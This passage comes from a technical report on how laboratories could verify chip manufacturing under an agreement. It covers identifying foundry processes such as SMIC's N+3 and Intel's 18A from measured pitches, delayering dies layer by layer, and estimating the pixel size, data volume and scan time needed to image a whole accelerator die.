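SMIC, China's most advanced foundry, uses the same gate pitch as TSMC's N6 process, so a laboratory that measured only the gates could not tell the two processes apart. It could easily distinguish them by their M1 wires, because SMIC fits three wires to every two gates, while N6 has one wire per gate. Samsung also uses the three-to-two ratio on recent processes, and TSMC has used it on others, so a laboratory identifies a process by its combination of dimensions, together with design choices such as where the contact to the gate sits.

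The wires also show traces of how the fab printed them. Light from the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines is too coarse to print lines 32 nm apart in one step. A fab can instead print lines farther apart, coat their sides with a thin film and remove the original lines, leaving two lines for each one printed. Repeating the procedure gives four. Small errors in the first printing then recur in a regular pattern. On the Kirin 9030, the widths of the lowest wires alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm, and the spacing between fin pairs alternates between 78 and 88 nm. Ahmad and Wagner concluded that the fab had printed lines 128 nm apart and divided that spacing by four to make the fins.

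The analysts would not say which lithography machines had made which layer, because their images distinguish double from quadruple patterning but do not show the wavelength of the light. An agreement that barred a fab from using extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which can print equally fine lines directly, could therefore not rely on the cross-section alone.

### From pitches to density

Gate pitch and cell height together give an estimate of how densely a process packs transistors. The usual example is a two-input NAND gate, a standard cell whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. It has four transistors and two gate lines, each of which controls two of them. The cell is three gate pitches wide, because it needs one more pitch for the boundary with its neighbour. On N+3:

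- width = 3 × 57 nm = 171 nm
- area = 171 nm × 228 nm ≈ 39,000 nm², or 0.039 µm²
- density = 4 ÷ 0.039 µm² ≈ 103 transistors per µm², or 103 million per mm²

The same calculation for N6, with its 240 nm cell, gives 97 million. Both results are lower than the published densities because Ahmad and Wagner use the Bohr metric, which gives the NAND cell a weight of 60% and a scan flip-flop 40%. A scan flip-flop is a larger cell that stores one bit and packs its transistors more tightly. The metric gives exactly their figures of 113.4 and 107.7 million if the flip-flop has 32 transistors and is 19 gate pitches wide.

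The calculation assumes that neighbouring cells share a single boundary line. Older processes used a double boundary, which would make the NAND cell four pitches wide and reduce the N+3 result to 77 million. An analyst therefore has to examine the cells' edges as well as measure their pitch.

Multiplying transistor density by die area gives an upper limit on the number of transistors, roughly 16 billion for the Kirin 9030 at about 140 mm². The true number is lower because no designer can fill a whole die with the densest cells. Even in the chip's largest cache, a very regular structure, the memory cells reach only 66% of their theoretical maximum density.

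### Two Huawei processors

When Huawei released the Kirin 9030 in late 2025, SMIC had published no plans for a process beyond N+2, the 7 nm-class technology in Huawei's earlier phones. Observers guessed that the new chip used a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or an improved N+2. On 11 December, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process as N+3, based on structural and dimensional measurements. N+3 is a scaled-down version of SMIC's 7 nm-class technology and is still significantly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* lists the fin, gate and metal pitches, the via dimensions and the lithography used at each layer, which together establish how SMIC built the chip.

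TechInsights sells its measurements to subscribers. SemiAnalysis published detailed numbers six months later, and they agree with TechInsights' ranking. On the Bohr metric, N+3 has 113 million transistors per mm² and TSMC's 5 nm process has about 138 million. SemiAnalysis competes with TechInsights and would have gained from finding an error, so the agreement is some evidence that the ranking is correct, although SemiAnalysis's analysts already knew which process to expect.

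SMIC's N+2 and N+3 processes also have similar dimensions. Between N+2 and N+3, the gate pitch fell from 63 to 57 nm and the cell height from 252 to 228 nm, but the M3 wires stayed at 44 nm and the two thick top layers kept their pitches of 1,920 and 4,600 nm. SMIC also kept the three-to-two ratio of M1 wires to gates. A laboratory with an N+2 chip could therefore have connected the Kirin 9030 to SMIC even if Huawei had sold it without a name.

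Some observers suspected that SMIC had made the Kirin 9006C, the 5 nm processor in Huawei's Qingyun L540 laptop, despite having no EUV machines. TechInsights took the laptop apart for Bloomberg News and traced the chip to TSMC, which had made it in 2020, around the time American sanctions cut Huawei off from the foundry. The South China Morning Post carried Bloomberg's report as *Huawei teardown shows 5-nm laptop chip made in Taiwan, not China*.

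TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* attributes the laptop's processor to TSMC's 5 nm process with "high confidence" on two grounds. The die has the same wiring stack and process node as the Kirin 9000, an older Huawei processor that TSMC made on that process, and the two chips' packages are similar. TechInsights published no pitch measurements with the statement, so the public evidence is its comparison with a chip it had already analysed. Measuring the gate pitch would have been easy enough, since gates repeat about every 50 nm on a 5 nm chip and every 63 nm on SMIC's N+2, a difference of 130 nm across ten gates.

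The evidence for a chip's production date is weaker than the evidence for its foundry. TechInsights reported that the chip was packaged in week 35 of 2020, but such dates normally come from the code on the package, which is easy to forge. If an agreement banned production from a certain date, a state could claim that a newly made chip came from old stock. A cross-section would refute this only if the manufacturing process was introduced after that date.

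### Gate-all-around chips

The stacked sheets of a gate-all-around transistor are fairly easy to recognise. TechInsights' *Samsung SF3 (2nd Gen 3nm GAA) in Exynos W1000 Processor Confirmed* reports that an SEM was enough to see the sheets at gate level in a smartwatch chip, before detailed measurements were available.

TechInsights has since published analyses of larger chips. It examined Samsung's Exynos 2500, a 3 nm phone processor, in November 2025, and its *Samsung Exynos 2600 (2nm SF2) Process Analysis* (2026) covers Samsung's first 2 nm processor. It used the Panther Lake laptop processor to study Intel's 18A process. Its *Intel Panther Lake 18A (16th Gen Ultra X7 358H) Process Analysis* (2026) combines SEM, TEM and materials analysis, and its *Intel Panther Lake 18A (16th Gen Ultra X7 358H) Transistor Characterization* (2026) reports that each transistor has four stacked sheets.

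Measuring the sheets takes more care than measuring fins. Gate metal and insulator surround each sheet, so a slice thicker than the sheet's width includes some of both in front of the silicon and behind it, which blurs the sheet's surfaces in the image. A cut in the other direction has to stay inside a single gate. *3D Atomic-Scale Metrology of Strain Relaxation and Roughness in Gate-All-Around (GAA) Transistors* (2025) used electron ptychography on a slice 30 to 40 nm thick that a commercial laboratory had prepared. The microscope recorded how electrons scattered at each of 65,536 points, and software reconstructed the atoms at several depths. This technique can measure how rough a sheet's surface is, but each scan covered only 10 to 20 nm, less than half a gate pitch. To identify a foundry, a laboratory needs ordinary pitch measurements from a much wider area.

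Intel's 18A complicates those measurements too. It supplies power through wiring on the back of the die, so a complete cross-section has to include the layers below the transistors as well as those above. Moving the power wiring leaves more room on the front, which lets Intel space its lowest wires further apart. Their pitch is 36 nm in Panther Lake, compared with 32.5 nm on SMIC's N+3, yet 18A is by far the denser process. An inspector who judged density by the narrowest metal pitch would wrongly rank N+3 ahead of 18A. The back wiring apparently also blurred an enthusiast's photograph of the Panther Lake compute die, according to HotHardware's *Intel Panther Lake-H High-Res Die Shots Reveal 18A CPU Design*.

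Density estimates for these processes are inconsistent. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* reports TechInsights' estimates for high-density cells: 313 million transistors per mm² for TSMC's N2, 238 million for 18A and 231 million for Samsung's SF2. TechInsights based these on company disclosures, before it had chips to cut. Ahmad and Wagner say that N+3 is 38% less dense than 18A's high-density cells, which implies only about 184 million for 18A. That figure fits the Bohr metric with a gate pitch of 50 nm and the 160 nm cell height in Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology*. The same formula gives about 164 million for Intel's 180 nm high-performance cells, which Panther Lake mostly uses. Since these estimates give three densities for 18A, an agreement limiting density would need to specify the formula and the type of cell.

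The main gap is the lack of public measurements of TSMC's N2, which entered volume production in December 2025. TechInsights' July 2026 webinar, *Intel 18A vs Samsung SF2 vs TSMC N2* (2026), compared the three 2 nm-class processes but listed only Panther Lake and the Exynos 2600, and no N2 chip. Apple announced the A20 Pro, a 2 nm phone processor, on 9 September, and TechInsights promised in *Apple iPhone 18 Preview* to examine its process. Until a laboratory publishes dimensions from a confirmed N2 chip, analysts without access to unpublished measurements can describe an unfamiliar gate-all-around die but cannot confidently match it to TSMC.

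### Small samples and shared processes

The widest slice images from the Kirin 9030 cover 4.6 µm. If the slice was 30 nm thick, it sampled about one billionth of the die's area. Such a small sample is acceptable for measuring the gate pitch, which a process normally fixes across all of a chip's logic, but it is much less reliable for features that vary from block to block. Ahmad and Wagner found only one type of logic cell in the Kirin 9030, with two fins per transistor, and inferred that SMIC offers a narrower choice than TSMC, which has two- and three-fin versions on N6. A few more cuts could reveal another type.

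They also warn that their fin measurements come from "a handful of cuts" and that the absolute values are approximate. The N6 fins repeated every 34 nm, against a published 33 nm for N7, whose pitches N6 inherits. The M2 wires on the same chip measured about 43 nm against an expected 40 nm, probably because the wiring was sparse where they cut. A treaty laboratory would want written tolerances before opening a sample, or the two sides could argue over a one-nanometre difference. It could also cut and measure dies from a declared wafer with the same instruments, so that any error in the scale affected both sets of measurements.

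A matching dimension does not establish the node's name. Samsung's SF2 is arguably a renamed SF3P, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*. An agreement that restricted "2 nm" chips would encourage manufacturers to label them as a less advanced node.

The dimensions also do not show the process's yield, the share of chips that work. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that N+3 is unsuitable for data-centre processors because their dies are much larger than a phone chip's and too few would work. This is a forecast based on die size, the limits of DUV lithography and the newness of the process. A laboratory that receives only working chips cannot tell how many failed.

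The hardest case for an inspector is the same process running at two plants. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, at the government's direction. If Hua Hong copies the process closely, its dies will have the same pitches, the same cell height and the same patterning errors in roughly the same places. Small differences between the two plants' machines might show up in film thicknesses or trace impurities, but a laboratory would need reference dies from both plants to look for them. If an agreement permitted N+3 at one site and forbade it at another, inspectors would have to establish where a chip was made from the fab's records or by seeing the wafer leave the line.

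## Removing the layers one at a time

A cross-section shows the order, thickness and material of the layers, so a laboratory can then start delayering a second die. A technician exposes one layer of wires over as wide an area as possible, then stops so a colleague can photograph it in an SEM. They repeat this for each layer until the circuit is gone. *CRESS* (2026), which proposes a way to score reverse engineering attacks on chips, counts up to 1,000 separate images for one layer.

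The surface has to stay flat as layers are removed. A large AI processor is about 26 mm wide, and its lowest metal layers are only tens of nanometres thick. If the technician removes 50 nm more from one edge than from the other, a slope of about 2 mm per kilometre, the image may show one layer on the left and another on the right. Small uneven patches also cause problems. Karadağ and colleagues report that leftover material distorts the image and collects charge from the microscope's beam, while excessive milling erases part of the layer.

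| Method | What removes the material | Area treated together | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet etching | A liquid that dissolves certain materials | Whole die | The liquid also eats sideways |
| Polishing | An abrasive pad, often with a reactive liquid | Whole die | Edges wear faster than the middle |
| Plasma etching | A reactive gas that turns the material into vapour | Whole die or wafer | Copper contaminates the chamber |
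| Focused ion beam | Fast ions that knock atoms out of a small spot | Usually well under 1 mm² | Too slow for a whole die |
| Broad ion beam | The same, with a beam wider than the die | One or a few dies | Materials wear at different rates |
| Laser, then FIB | Light pulses, then ions for the last part | Limited by the FIB | Uneven depth, possible damage |

### Chemicals, polishing pads and plasmas

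Wet etching works best when the chip contains a material that the liquid cannot dissolve. Fabs line copper wires with a thin film of tantalum compounds to keep the copper from leaking into the insulation. Ferric chloride dissolves copper but barely dissolves the tantalum film, so it removes the copper from one layer of vias and stops before reaching the wires below. Without this barrier, the liquid keeps etching downward. It also etches in every direction, so it undercuts features from the side and destroys several layers at once near the edges of the die.

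Each material needs its own chemical. *Whole-Chip Delayering for Failure Analysis and Quality Assurance* (Douglass and Godin, 2023) lists hydrochloric and sulphuric acid, hydrogen peroxide and ferric chloride among the usual ones, with light polishing between etches to clean the surface. Douglass and Godin work for Denton Vacuum, which sells a rival method, but the studies that use wet etching describe much the same routine.

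To polish a die, a technician mounts it on a holder and presses it against a rotating pad. The liquid on the pad contains fine particles and, in chemical-mechanical polishing, reagents that soften the surface. The method is cheap and covers the whole die, but no holder is perfectly parallel to the pad, and the corners wear away first. Douglass and Godin say that the uneven wear leaves only a small usable area, and that an operator cannot reliably stop at a chosen metal layer without repeated inspection.

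One remedy is to surround the die with sacrificial material, so that the rounding affects that material instead of the die's edges. Inspectors who have taken a whole wafer could get the same protection by cutting out the die with parts of the neighbouring dies still attached. Protecting the edges would matter on an accelerator, because the die's connections to the HBM run along them.

Plasma etching can remove some materials very precisely, but copper does not readily form a vapour and tends to settle inside the machine, which then can't go back to making chips. *Plasma-based method for delayering of circuits* describes a patented process from Sandia National Laboratories, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, for stripping entire dies or wafers from the front. One version uses a gas that removes everything in a layer at about the same rate. The other alternates between two gases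 that attack different materials. Sandia claims precision down to a single layer of atoms.

### Ion beams and lasers

Fast argon or xenon ions remove material mainly by knocking atoms off the surface, whatever the material. According to Douglass and Godin, one material may wear away about twice as fast as another under an ion beam, whereas with chemicals the difference can be several orders of magnitude. These similar rates make it much easier to remove copper and glass together and leave a flat surface.

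A focused ion beam removes layers very accurately, but only over very small areas. *Advanced characterization of emerging semiconductor devices* gives about 20 by 20 µm for gallium beams and 100 by 100 µm for xenon beams. Covering an 800 mm² accelerator die would take two million gallium fields or 80,000 xenon fields per layer. In 2017, analysts used a xenon beam to strip a larger area, about 800 by 800 µm, from the back of an Opteron, an AMD server processor. Even with fields that size, the accelerator die would need 1,250 per layer, and the analyst would have to match the depth of neighbouring fields.

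A broad ion beam avoids the problem by covering the whole die. The beam is 5 to 20 cm wide and comes from a source based on spacecraft engines. It is strongest at the centre, so operators place one or a few dies there, and most of the ions miss them.

Operators tilt the sample to even out the remaining differences in how fast materials wear away. In Denton's test, aluminium and silicon dioxide wore away at the same rate when the beam struck at about 70 degrees. Aluminium wore away faster than silicon dioxide below that angle and more slowly above it. The right setting for a real chip also depends on how much metal it contains, how wide its lines are and how the fab deposited the films, so the operator has to tune the process for each design and each fab. A treaty laboratory that received an unfamiliar accelerator would probably use up one or two dies on tuning.

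Another equipment maker, scia Systems, markets ion beam machines for failure analysis of full wafers and large dies. Semicon Leaders Asia's *scia Systems Expands Ion Beam Etching Capabilities to Advance Whole-Wafer Failure Analysis* mentions AI processors as a source of demand. This is a sales announcement, but it shows that companies expect laboratories to want these machines for very large dies.

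In *Rapid Chip Reverse Engineering Using Laser, FIB, and SEM*, Maniscalco, Choi and colleagues at the University of Connecticut report that combining a laser with a FIB is orders of magnitude faster than using a FIB alone. Their laser pulses lasted a few hundred femtoseconds, short enough to remove material before much heat could spread. The laser cut to just above the layer of interest, and the FIB polished away the rest. With tuned settings, the laser exposed one buried metal layer without any polishing.

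Practitioners on a panel at the 2025 meeting on sample preparation called laser delayering inconsistent and potentially damaging, according to Electronic Device Failure Analysis. They preferred combining dry etching, which uses gases or ions, with mechanical polishing. The Connecticut demonstration also does not reduce the area problem, since a FIB still has to finish most layers. The laser's best use in a treaty laboratory might be to dig quickly down to a single block of circuitry that both sides have agreed to examine.

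### Knowing when to stop

All of these methods need endpoint detection, a way of telling that the right layer has appeared before the tool cuts into the next one. The simplest way is to stop often and look. An optical microscope cannot resolve features much smaller than 200 nm, but the colour of a transparent insulating film changes with its thickness, so a colour photograph can show where on the die more material has been removed. An SEM shows the wires, but using one means moving the die each time.

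An operator can track the progress of ion milling by measuring the material that comes off the surface. Denton's machine feeds some of the ejected ions into a mass spectrometer, which sorts them by weight. The copper signal rises as the beam enters a metal layer and falls as it leaves, while the tantalum signal rises at the vias. Douglass and Godin explain that on a chip with seven copper layers, the operator can program the machine to stop at the third rise in copper, which is the fifth metal layer from the bottom. The machine cannot easily track silicon, because a silicon ion weighs about the same as a nitrogen molecule from air left in the chamber.

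The count works only if the operator knows how many layers the chip has and what they are made of, which is another reason to cut a cross-section first. The spectrometer also collects ions from the whole die at once. If removal is a layer ahead in one corner, the spectrometer will detect copper from that corner while the rest of the die is still at the via layer, and the peaks will blur.

In a FIB, the electric current that flows from the sample through the stage changes with the exposed material, and the operator can monitor it. *Failure analysis on advanced logic devices*, a Thermo Fisher white paper by Kirby and Gu, shows this signal for a 5 nm chip milled from its tenth metal layer down to the transistor contacts. The current rises and falls once for each layer.

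### Twenty-four layers at 45 nm

*A Sample Preparation Workflow for Delayering* (Patel, Baur and colleagues, 2021) shows that a single chip could need many methods, even on an older process. Battelle, an American research organisation, and the Air Force Research Laboratory stripped a chip made on a 45 nm process, which fabs introduced around 2007. The chip had 24 feature layers, made up of eleven metal layers, ten via layers, the contacts, the gates and the silicon of the transistors.

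The top metal layer was more than 2 µm thick, and a flat diamond film ground it down quickly. Polishing with silica particles 50 nm across removed the next six. Below them the wires were only 70 to 100 nm wide, so a stray particle could hide or destroy a whole feature. The soft copper also smeared from one wire to the next, which looks like a connection in an image. The team changed to a slurry containing a chemical that slows the removal of copper. For most of the via layers, they emptied the holes with ferric chloride and photographed them.

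The researchers could not get a clear image of the lowest via layer from the front, because the layer was thin and the tungsten contacts beneath it showed through in the electron image. They therefore mounted another die face down, thinned its silicon to about 70 µm and removed the rest with xenon difluoride, a gas that etches silicon but barely affects glass. This chip had a buried layer of glass beneath its transistors, which stopped the etching. They then used a xenon FIB to remove about 50 nm at a time until the copper appeared. They reached the transistors' gates and silicon the same way.

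This work covered a region of about 500 by 100 µm, which held a serial peripheral interface, the small circuit a chip uses to exchange data with its neighbours. An 800 mm² accelerator die has 16,000 times the area. Each 50 nm step of the xenon FIB took 10 to 15 minutes over this region, so at that rate one step across an accelerator would take at least 110 days. Patel and colleagues expected polishing and wet etching to become less useful on newer processes, and those techniques have become outdated faster than the rest of their method.

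### A 10 nm chip from the back

In *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits*, DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues (2025) worked only from the back of the chip, not the front. DiBattista works for Varioscale, a California company that makes equipment for preparing chip samples, and Chivas for the defence contractor L3Harris. Much of the work came out of RAVEN, a programme of the American intelligence agencies' research arm that aimed to analyse complete 10 nm chips.

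1. Technicians grind the back of the die until less than 5 µm of silicon remains.
2. They scan it with an SEM. Regions that the fab treated with different impurities charge up differently under the beam and appear lighter or darker, which shows which transistors are of which type. It also helps the analysts recognise the power and ground wires when they reach them.
3. Xenon difluoride removes the remaining silicon and stops at the isolation layer, the glass that fills the gaps between transistors.
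4. An argon beam removes the glass and then the wiring, while water vapour flows over the die.
5. Detectors watch for ultraviolet light from the surface, and the operator stops the beam when the next layer appears. An SEM with many parallel beams then photographs the layer, and the milling resumes.

The water keeps the surface flat by evening out the rates at which argon removes copper and glass. Water molecules stick to the surface and slow the removal of each material by a different amount. The vapour has to reach the whole die evenly, so the team replaced the usual narrow gas injector with a wide outlet. Their beam is also far wider than an ordinary FIB's, with a spot about 200 µm across, so it can scan a whole chip.

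The ultraviolet signal comes from atoms that the ions have knocked out of the surface. Silicon dioxide emits at about 250 nm, and copper and tungsten at about 325 nm. As the isolation layer wears through, the first signal fades and the second grows. The light comes only from the spot under the beam, so in principle the operator could see that one part of the die has been milled further than another. A mass spectrometer fed by a broad beam cannot show this. *Large Area Circuit Delayering from the Backside* (2024), a conference summary of the same method, says analysts had already established the technique on ordinary FIBs.

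A technician who starts from the back of the chip reaches the thinnest layers first, before errors have built up. Starting from the front means removing the thick upper wiring first. On the 45 nm chip, the top metal layer and the vias beneath it were together 4.7 µm thick. Removing them with 3% unevenness would make the surface vary by about 140 nm, as much as the full thickness of the thinnest metal layers below. From the back, 3% unevenness on a 50 nm layer would be 1.5 nm.

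The images show the lowest tungsten wires, then the vias and copper wires of the next layer, then the layer after that. The analysts judged the quality on blocks of memory, where the cells repeat in a recognisable pattern and a missing via stands out. They report uniformity of a few nanometres or better over the full chip, but the widest image whose size they give covers 64 by 50 µm, so outsiders have to take that claim largely on trust. They say the procedure can continue through the rest of the wiring, though their images end at the third metal level.

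The ion beam milled some areas too slowly, most clearly the decoupling capacitors, which are scattered through the logic and store charge to steady the power supply. The beam is positively charged, and the capacitors held on to that charge, which slowed the milling there. Remnants of the layer above stayed on the capacitors after the surrounding area was clean, and an analyst or the software that traces the wires could mistake them for part of the circuit. The team has since added an electron flood gun, which sprays the surface with negative charge. They expect this to fix the problem but have not reported that it does.

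In the second copper layer, some wires also looked brighter than others. The wires were intact, but DiBattista and colleagues say the variation made it difficult, if not impossible, for conventional software to trace them.

### Why the fins disappear

The xenon difluoride step destroys the transistors' fins. A fab carves the fins out of the wafer, so each fin is a ridge of silicon joined at its base to the silicon underneath. The isolation glass lies between the fins but not beneath them, so after the gas has etched away the bulk silicon, it continues up into the fins and leaves gaps in the glass where they stood. The 45 nm chip kept its transistors because its buried glass ran underneath them.

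A laboratory that wants only the wiring can tolerate this. The SEM scan has already distinguished the two types of transistor, and the lowest wires and their contacts remain in place. But the shape of the fins and the composition of the source and drain are lost. If an inspector needs them, the laboratory has to strip a second die without the gas, or at least stop the etch early. Stopping early is hard over a large area because nothing in the silicon marks the right depth. On the Opteron, a xenon beam removed the last of the silicon instead, and an electron beam at only 2 to 5 kV showed the differently treated regions around the contacts. This method preserved the structure but covered less than 1 mm².

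### Thinner layers and wiring on the back

Phones with 10 nm processors went on sale in 2017, and today's accelerators come from processes at least two generations newer. Karadağ and colleagues found that papers on recovering circuits mostly study even older processes, between 180 and 28 nm. Only four papers cover chips with FinFETs, and none cover gate-all-around transistors.

Engineers have delayered 5 nm chips, but in small windows. *A New Delayering Application Workflow in Advanced 5nm Technology Device* (Kim, Tsao and colleagues, 2021) describes using a xenon FIB because polishing by hand had become too hard to stop on the right layer. The cobalt in such chips also oxidises, which spoils electrical measurements. Thermo Fisher Scientific's product page shows an advanced logic chip delayered over 200 by 200 µm. That is enough for engineers looking for a single fault, but an accelerator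 die would need 20,000 such windows for each layer.

Thinner layers leave less room for error. Wires in the lowest layers are usually about twice as tall as they are wide. On SMIC's N+3 process they are a little over 20 nm wide, so the layer is about 45 nm thick. A technician who aims for the middle of that layer has a margin of about 20 nm in either direction across the whole die. At the 2025 meeting, practitioners were still arguing over how to keep such thin layers flat.

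More recent work is moving towards larger areas. ASM International's *Sample Preparation and Device De-processing II* (2025) lists a talk by the equipment maker Fischione on uniform, large-area delayering for reverse engineering, and one by the chipmaker NXP on delayering near the edge of a die. ASM International's October 2026 programme includes a talk by Nvidia engineers on milling large, warped packages and wiring stacks using a three-dimensional computer model of the sample. If the method works, the model could correct for the bending that a large die is bound to have once it is removed from its package. Government laboratories are also interested. *Backside Delayering of Integrated Circuits for Digital Forensic Analysis* (van der Biezen, Fukami and colleagues, 2026) comes from the Dutch and Swedish state forensic institutes. None of these titles mentions a complete chip below 10 nm,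 so the RAVEN work appears to be the most advanced whole-chip method in the open literature, though commercial laboratories may well be ahead of it.

Starting from the back of the chip loses its advantage in the newest processes, which put power wiring there. Intel's 18A already does this, and VLSI Symposium's *2026 IEEE Symposium on VLSI Technology Images and Captions* (2026) lists TSMC's A16, a process with power contacts on the back that TSMC intends for AI and high-performance computing. Future accelerators are therefore likely to have power wiring on the back.

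Such wiring blocks the infrared view of the transistors, and Kirby and Gu say a FIB has to clear a path before anyone can reach them from behind. *X‑Ray Assisted Device Alteration for 3DIC with Gate‑All‑Around Transistors* (2026) proposes using X-rays instead of infrared.

The order of the layers makes chips with back wiring harder to delayer. To build that wiring, a fab bonds the front of the wafer to a support wafer, turns it over and removes nearly all of the original silicon, including the thick slab that xenon difluoride would eat away in the 10 nm procedure. An analyst who starts from the back has to mill through the power wires, which are thickest on the outside, before reaching the transistors. An analyst who starts from the front has to remove the support wafer and then reaches the thickest signal wires first. On both routes, unevenness builds up as it would not in the 10 nm procedure.

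The back carries mostly power, which may make the work easier. If the analyst does not need a perfect record of it, the layers could be removed roughly until the last one or two. But the surface would still have to be flat to a few nanometres near the transistors, and nobody seems to have published a demonstration of that over a whole die.

### How many dies one analysis uses

One die may be enough if an inspector needs to see only a patch of each layer. A broad argon beam can cut a very shallow slope through the wiring, exposing all the layers side by side as bands. Maniscalco and colleagues used their laser to make a similar specimen, a staircase with steps at different depths. Either specimen would show the wiring pattern and the standard cells, but an inspector could not use it to follow a wire from one block to another.

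Full extraction on the 10 nm route needs at least three dies, one each for the cross-section, the wiring and the transistors. Torrance and James's practice of one die per layer would require sixteen for a chip with fifteen metal layers. But three dies are enough only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose that the laboratory has to expose fifteen layers in turn, that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, and that one failure ruins the die.

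| Chance that one layer comes out clean | Chance that one die survives all fifteen | Dies needed for a 90% chance of a complete set |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 74% | 2 |
| 95% | 46% | 4 |
| 90% | 21% | 10 |

These success rates are illustrations. At a 95% success rate, the analysis would take nine dies: four for the wiring, one for the cross-section, two for the transistors and two for tuning the tools. Five packages of an accelerator with two identical processor dies would supply enough, and a single wafer would supply several times that number. A chip with power wiring on its back would probably need more dies, since one might have to be delayered from the front and another from the back.

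The table is pessimistic in one respect, because a spoiled layer does not always ruin a die. The laboratory can photograph the same area on another die and combine the pictures. This is harmless for a company studying a rival's product, because all the dies come from the same masks. In a treaty inspection, however, someone may have altered only some of the dies. Images combined from several dies could then show a chip that nobody made, and they could miss the alteration if the laboratory photographed that layer on an unaltered die. If the laboratory records which die supplied each image, analysts can go back and check, provided they photographed enough of the same layer on more than one die.

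## Imaging a whole layer and joining the pictures

An SEM photographs an exposed layer by sweeping a fine beam of electrons across the surface in rows and measuring how many electrons come back from each point. Each point becomes one pixel. A large die has so many points that photographing its lowest layers can take far longer than exposing them. Each picture covers only a tiny area, so software has to join thousands or even millions of them.

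### Two kinds of returning electron

Some of the beam's electrons bounce off atomic nuclei and leave the sample with most of their energy. Heavier elements send back more of these backscattered electrons, so metals look bright and glass looks dark. The beam also knocks loose electrons from the sample itself. These secondary electrons have little energy and escape only from very near the surface. Edges and bumps release more of them, so images made from them show the surface's relief.

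Analysts usually choose backscattered electrons for metal layers and secondary electrons for transistor gates, according to Karadağ and colleagues. James, Torrance's co-author and now a fellow emeritus at TechInsights, explains the choice in an article on the company's workflow. Backscattered electrons come from below the surface, so scratches and dirt from delayering affect the image less. The strong contrast between metal and insulator also makes it easier for software to separate the two. But the microscope needs a higher voltage, a much larger beam current and more time on each pixel, and the image is less sharp. A secondary-electron image is faster to take and sharper, but it shows any debris between the wires.

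The best settings differ from one microscope to another, even for the same layer of the same chip, so two treaty laboratories examining the same die would produce pictures with different brightness and noise. Comparing the wires they found would work better than comparing the images.

### How small a pixel has to be

James gives a rule of thumb that each feature should be at least 5 to 10 pixels wide. The smallest feature that matters in a metal layer is often the gap between two wires, because software that misses a gap will treat the wires as connected. In Samsung's Exynos 990, a phone processor, the lowest wires repeat every 36 nm, but the gaps between them are only 6 nm wide. Each gap would be six pixels wide with 1 nm pixels but only three with 2 nm pixels, which is too few by this rule.

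The gap between wires depends on the process as well as the pitch. The Kirin 9030's lowest wires are closer together but only a little over 20 nm wide, which leaves gaps of about 10 nm. With 2 nm pixels, about five would fit across each gap, just enough to satisfy the rule. A laboratory can measure the gap on the cross-section it has already cut and set the pixel size before it starts on a layer.

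Higher layers need far less detail. The Kirin 9030's highest wires repeat every 4.6 µm, so if the gaps between them take up half of that, 230 nm pixels would be small enough. An optical microscope could photograph that layer.

### The amount of data

One square millimetre is 10¹² square nanometres, so an 800 mm² accelerator die needs 8 × 10¹⁴ pixels at 1 nm per pixel. An ordinary grey-scale image uses one byte per pixel, so a single layer takes about 800 terabytes. Doubling the pixel size cuts the storage to a quarter, so the same layer takes 200 terabytes at 2 nm and 50 terabytes at 4 nm. At 1 µm per pixel, which is fine enough for a floor plan, an image of the whole die takes less than a gigabyte.

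Suppose a die has fifteen metal layers and the laboratory uses larger pixels for layers with wider wires. The sizes below are illustrative.

| Metal layers | Pixel size | Data per layer | Data for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest four | 1 nm | 800 TB | 3,200 TB |
| Next four | 2 nm | 200 TB | 800 TB |
| Next four | 4 nm | 50 TB | 200 TB |
| Top three | 20 nm | 2 TB | 6 TB |

The total is about 4,200 terabytes, compared with 12,000 if the laboratory used 1 nm throughout. The lowest four layers make up three quarters of the 4,200. James also recommends photographing each region twice, once tuned to show the wires and once the vias, which would roughly double the total. Imaging the transistor gates at 1 nm would add 800 terabytes.

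Laboratories can reduce the storage needed by converting the pictures into outlines of the wires and discarding the pictures. Eberle and Zeidler (2018), in *Multi-Beam Scanning Electron Microscopy for High-Throughput Imaging in Connectomics Research*, estimate that outlines take up 100 to 1,000 times less space in brain imaging, which has the same storage problem. A treaty laboratory might have to keep the original pictures anyway, because the layer would no longer exist and they would be the only evidence of what it contained if the inspected state disputed a finding.

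### Imaging time

The time to scan a layer, leaving out pauses and overlaps, is

time = area ÷ (area of one pixel × pixels per second).

The rate varies widely between instruments. A careful scan with one beam might take 2 µs per pixel, or half a million pixels per second, while a fast one can reach 20 million per second. *Advances in Multi-Beam SEM Technology for High-Throughput Defect Inspection* (Dellemann, Kemen and colleagues, 2015) estimates that a single beam working at the faster rate would take 13 months to inspect a 300 mm wafer with 10 nm pixels. One layer of an accelerator die imaged with 1 nm pixels has slightly more pixels than that wafer.

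| One layer of an 800 mm² die | 1 nm pixels | 2 nm pixels | 4 nm pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One beam, 0.5 million pixels per second | 51 years | 13 years | 3 years |
| One beam, 20 million pixels per second | 463 days | 116 days | 29 days |
| 91 beams, 3 terabytes per hour | Too fine for the instrument | Too fine for the instrument | 17 hours |

Scanning faster with a single beam makes the image noisier, because the detector collects fewer electrons from each pixel. The usual cure is to increase the current, but electrons repel one another, so a denser beam spreads out and blurs the picture. *High-resolution, high-throughput imaging with a multibeam scanning electron microscope* (Eberle, Mikula and colleagues, 2015) explains that detectors also have a maximum speed, partly because electrons of different energies reach them at different times.

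They sent 61 weak beams down one microscope column, each with its own detector. The beams land 12 µm apart in a hexagonal pattern and scan together, so each produces a small picture that slightly overlaps those of its neighbours. Spreading the current over a larger volume reduces the repulsion between electrons. The instrument could in theory record 1.22 billion pixels per second. In demonstrations it ran at 0.72 billion on a test chip with a conductive coating, and at 0.18 billion on a piece of human bone. They used more electrons per pixel on the bone than on the chip, so the speed depends on the sample's contrast as well as on the microscope.

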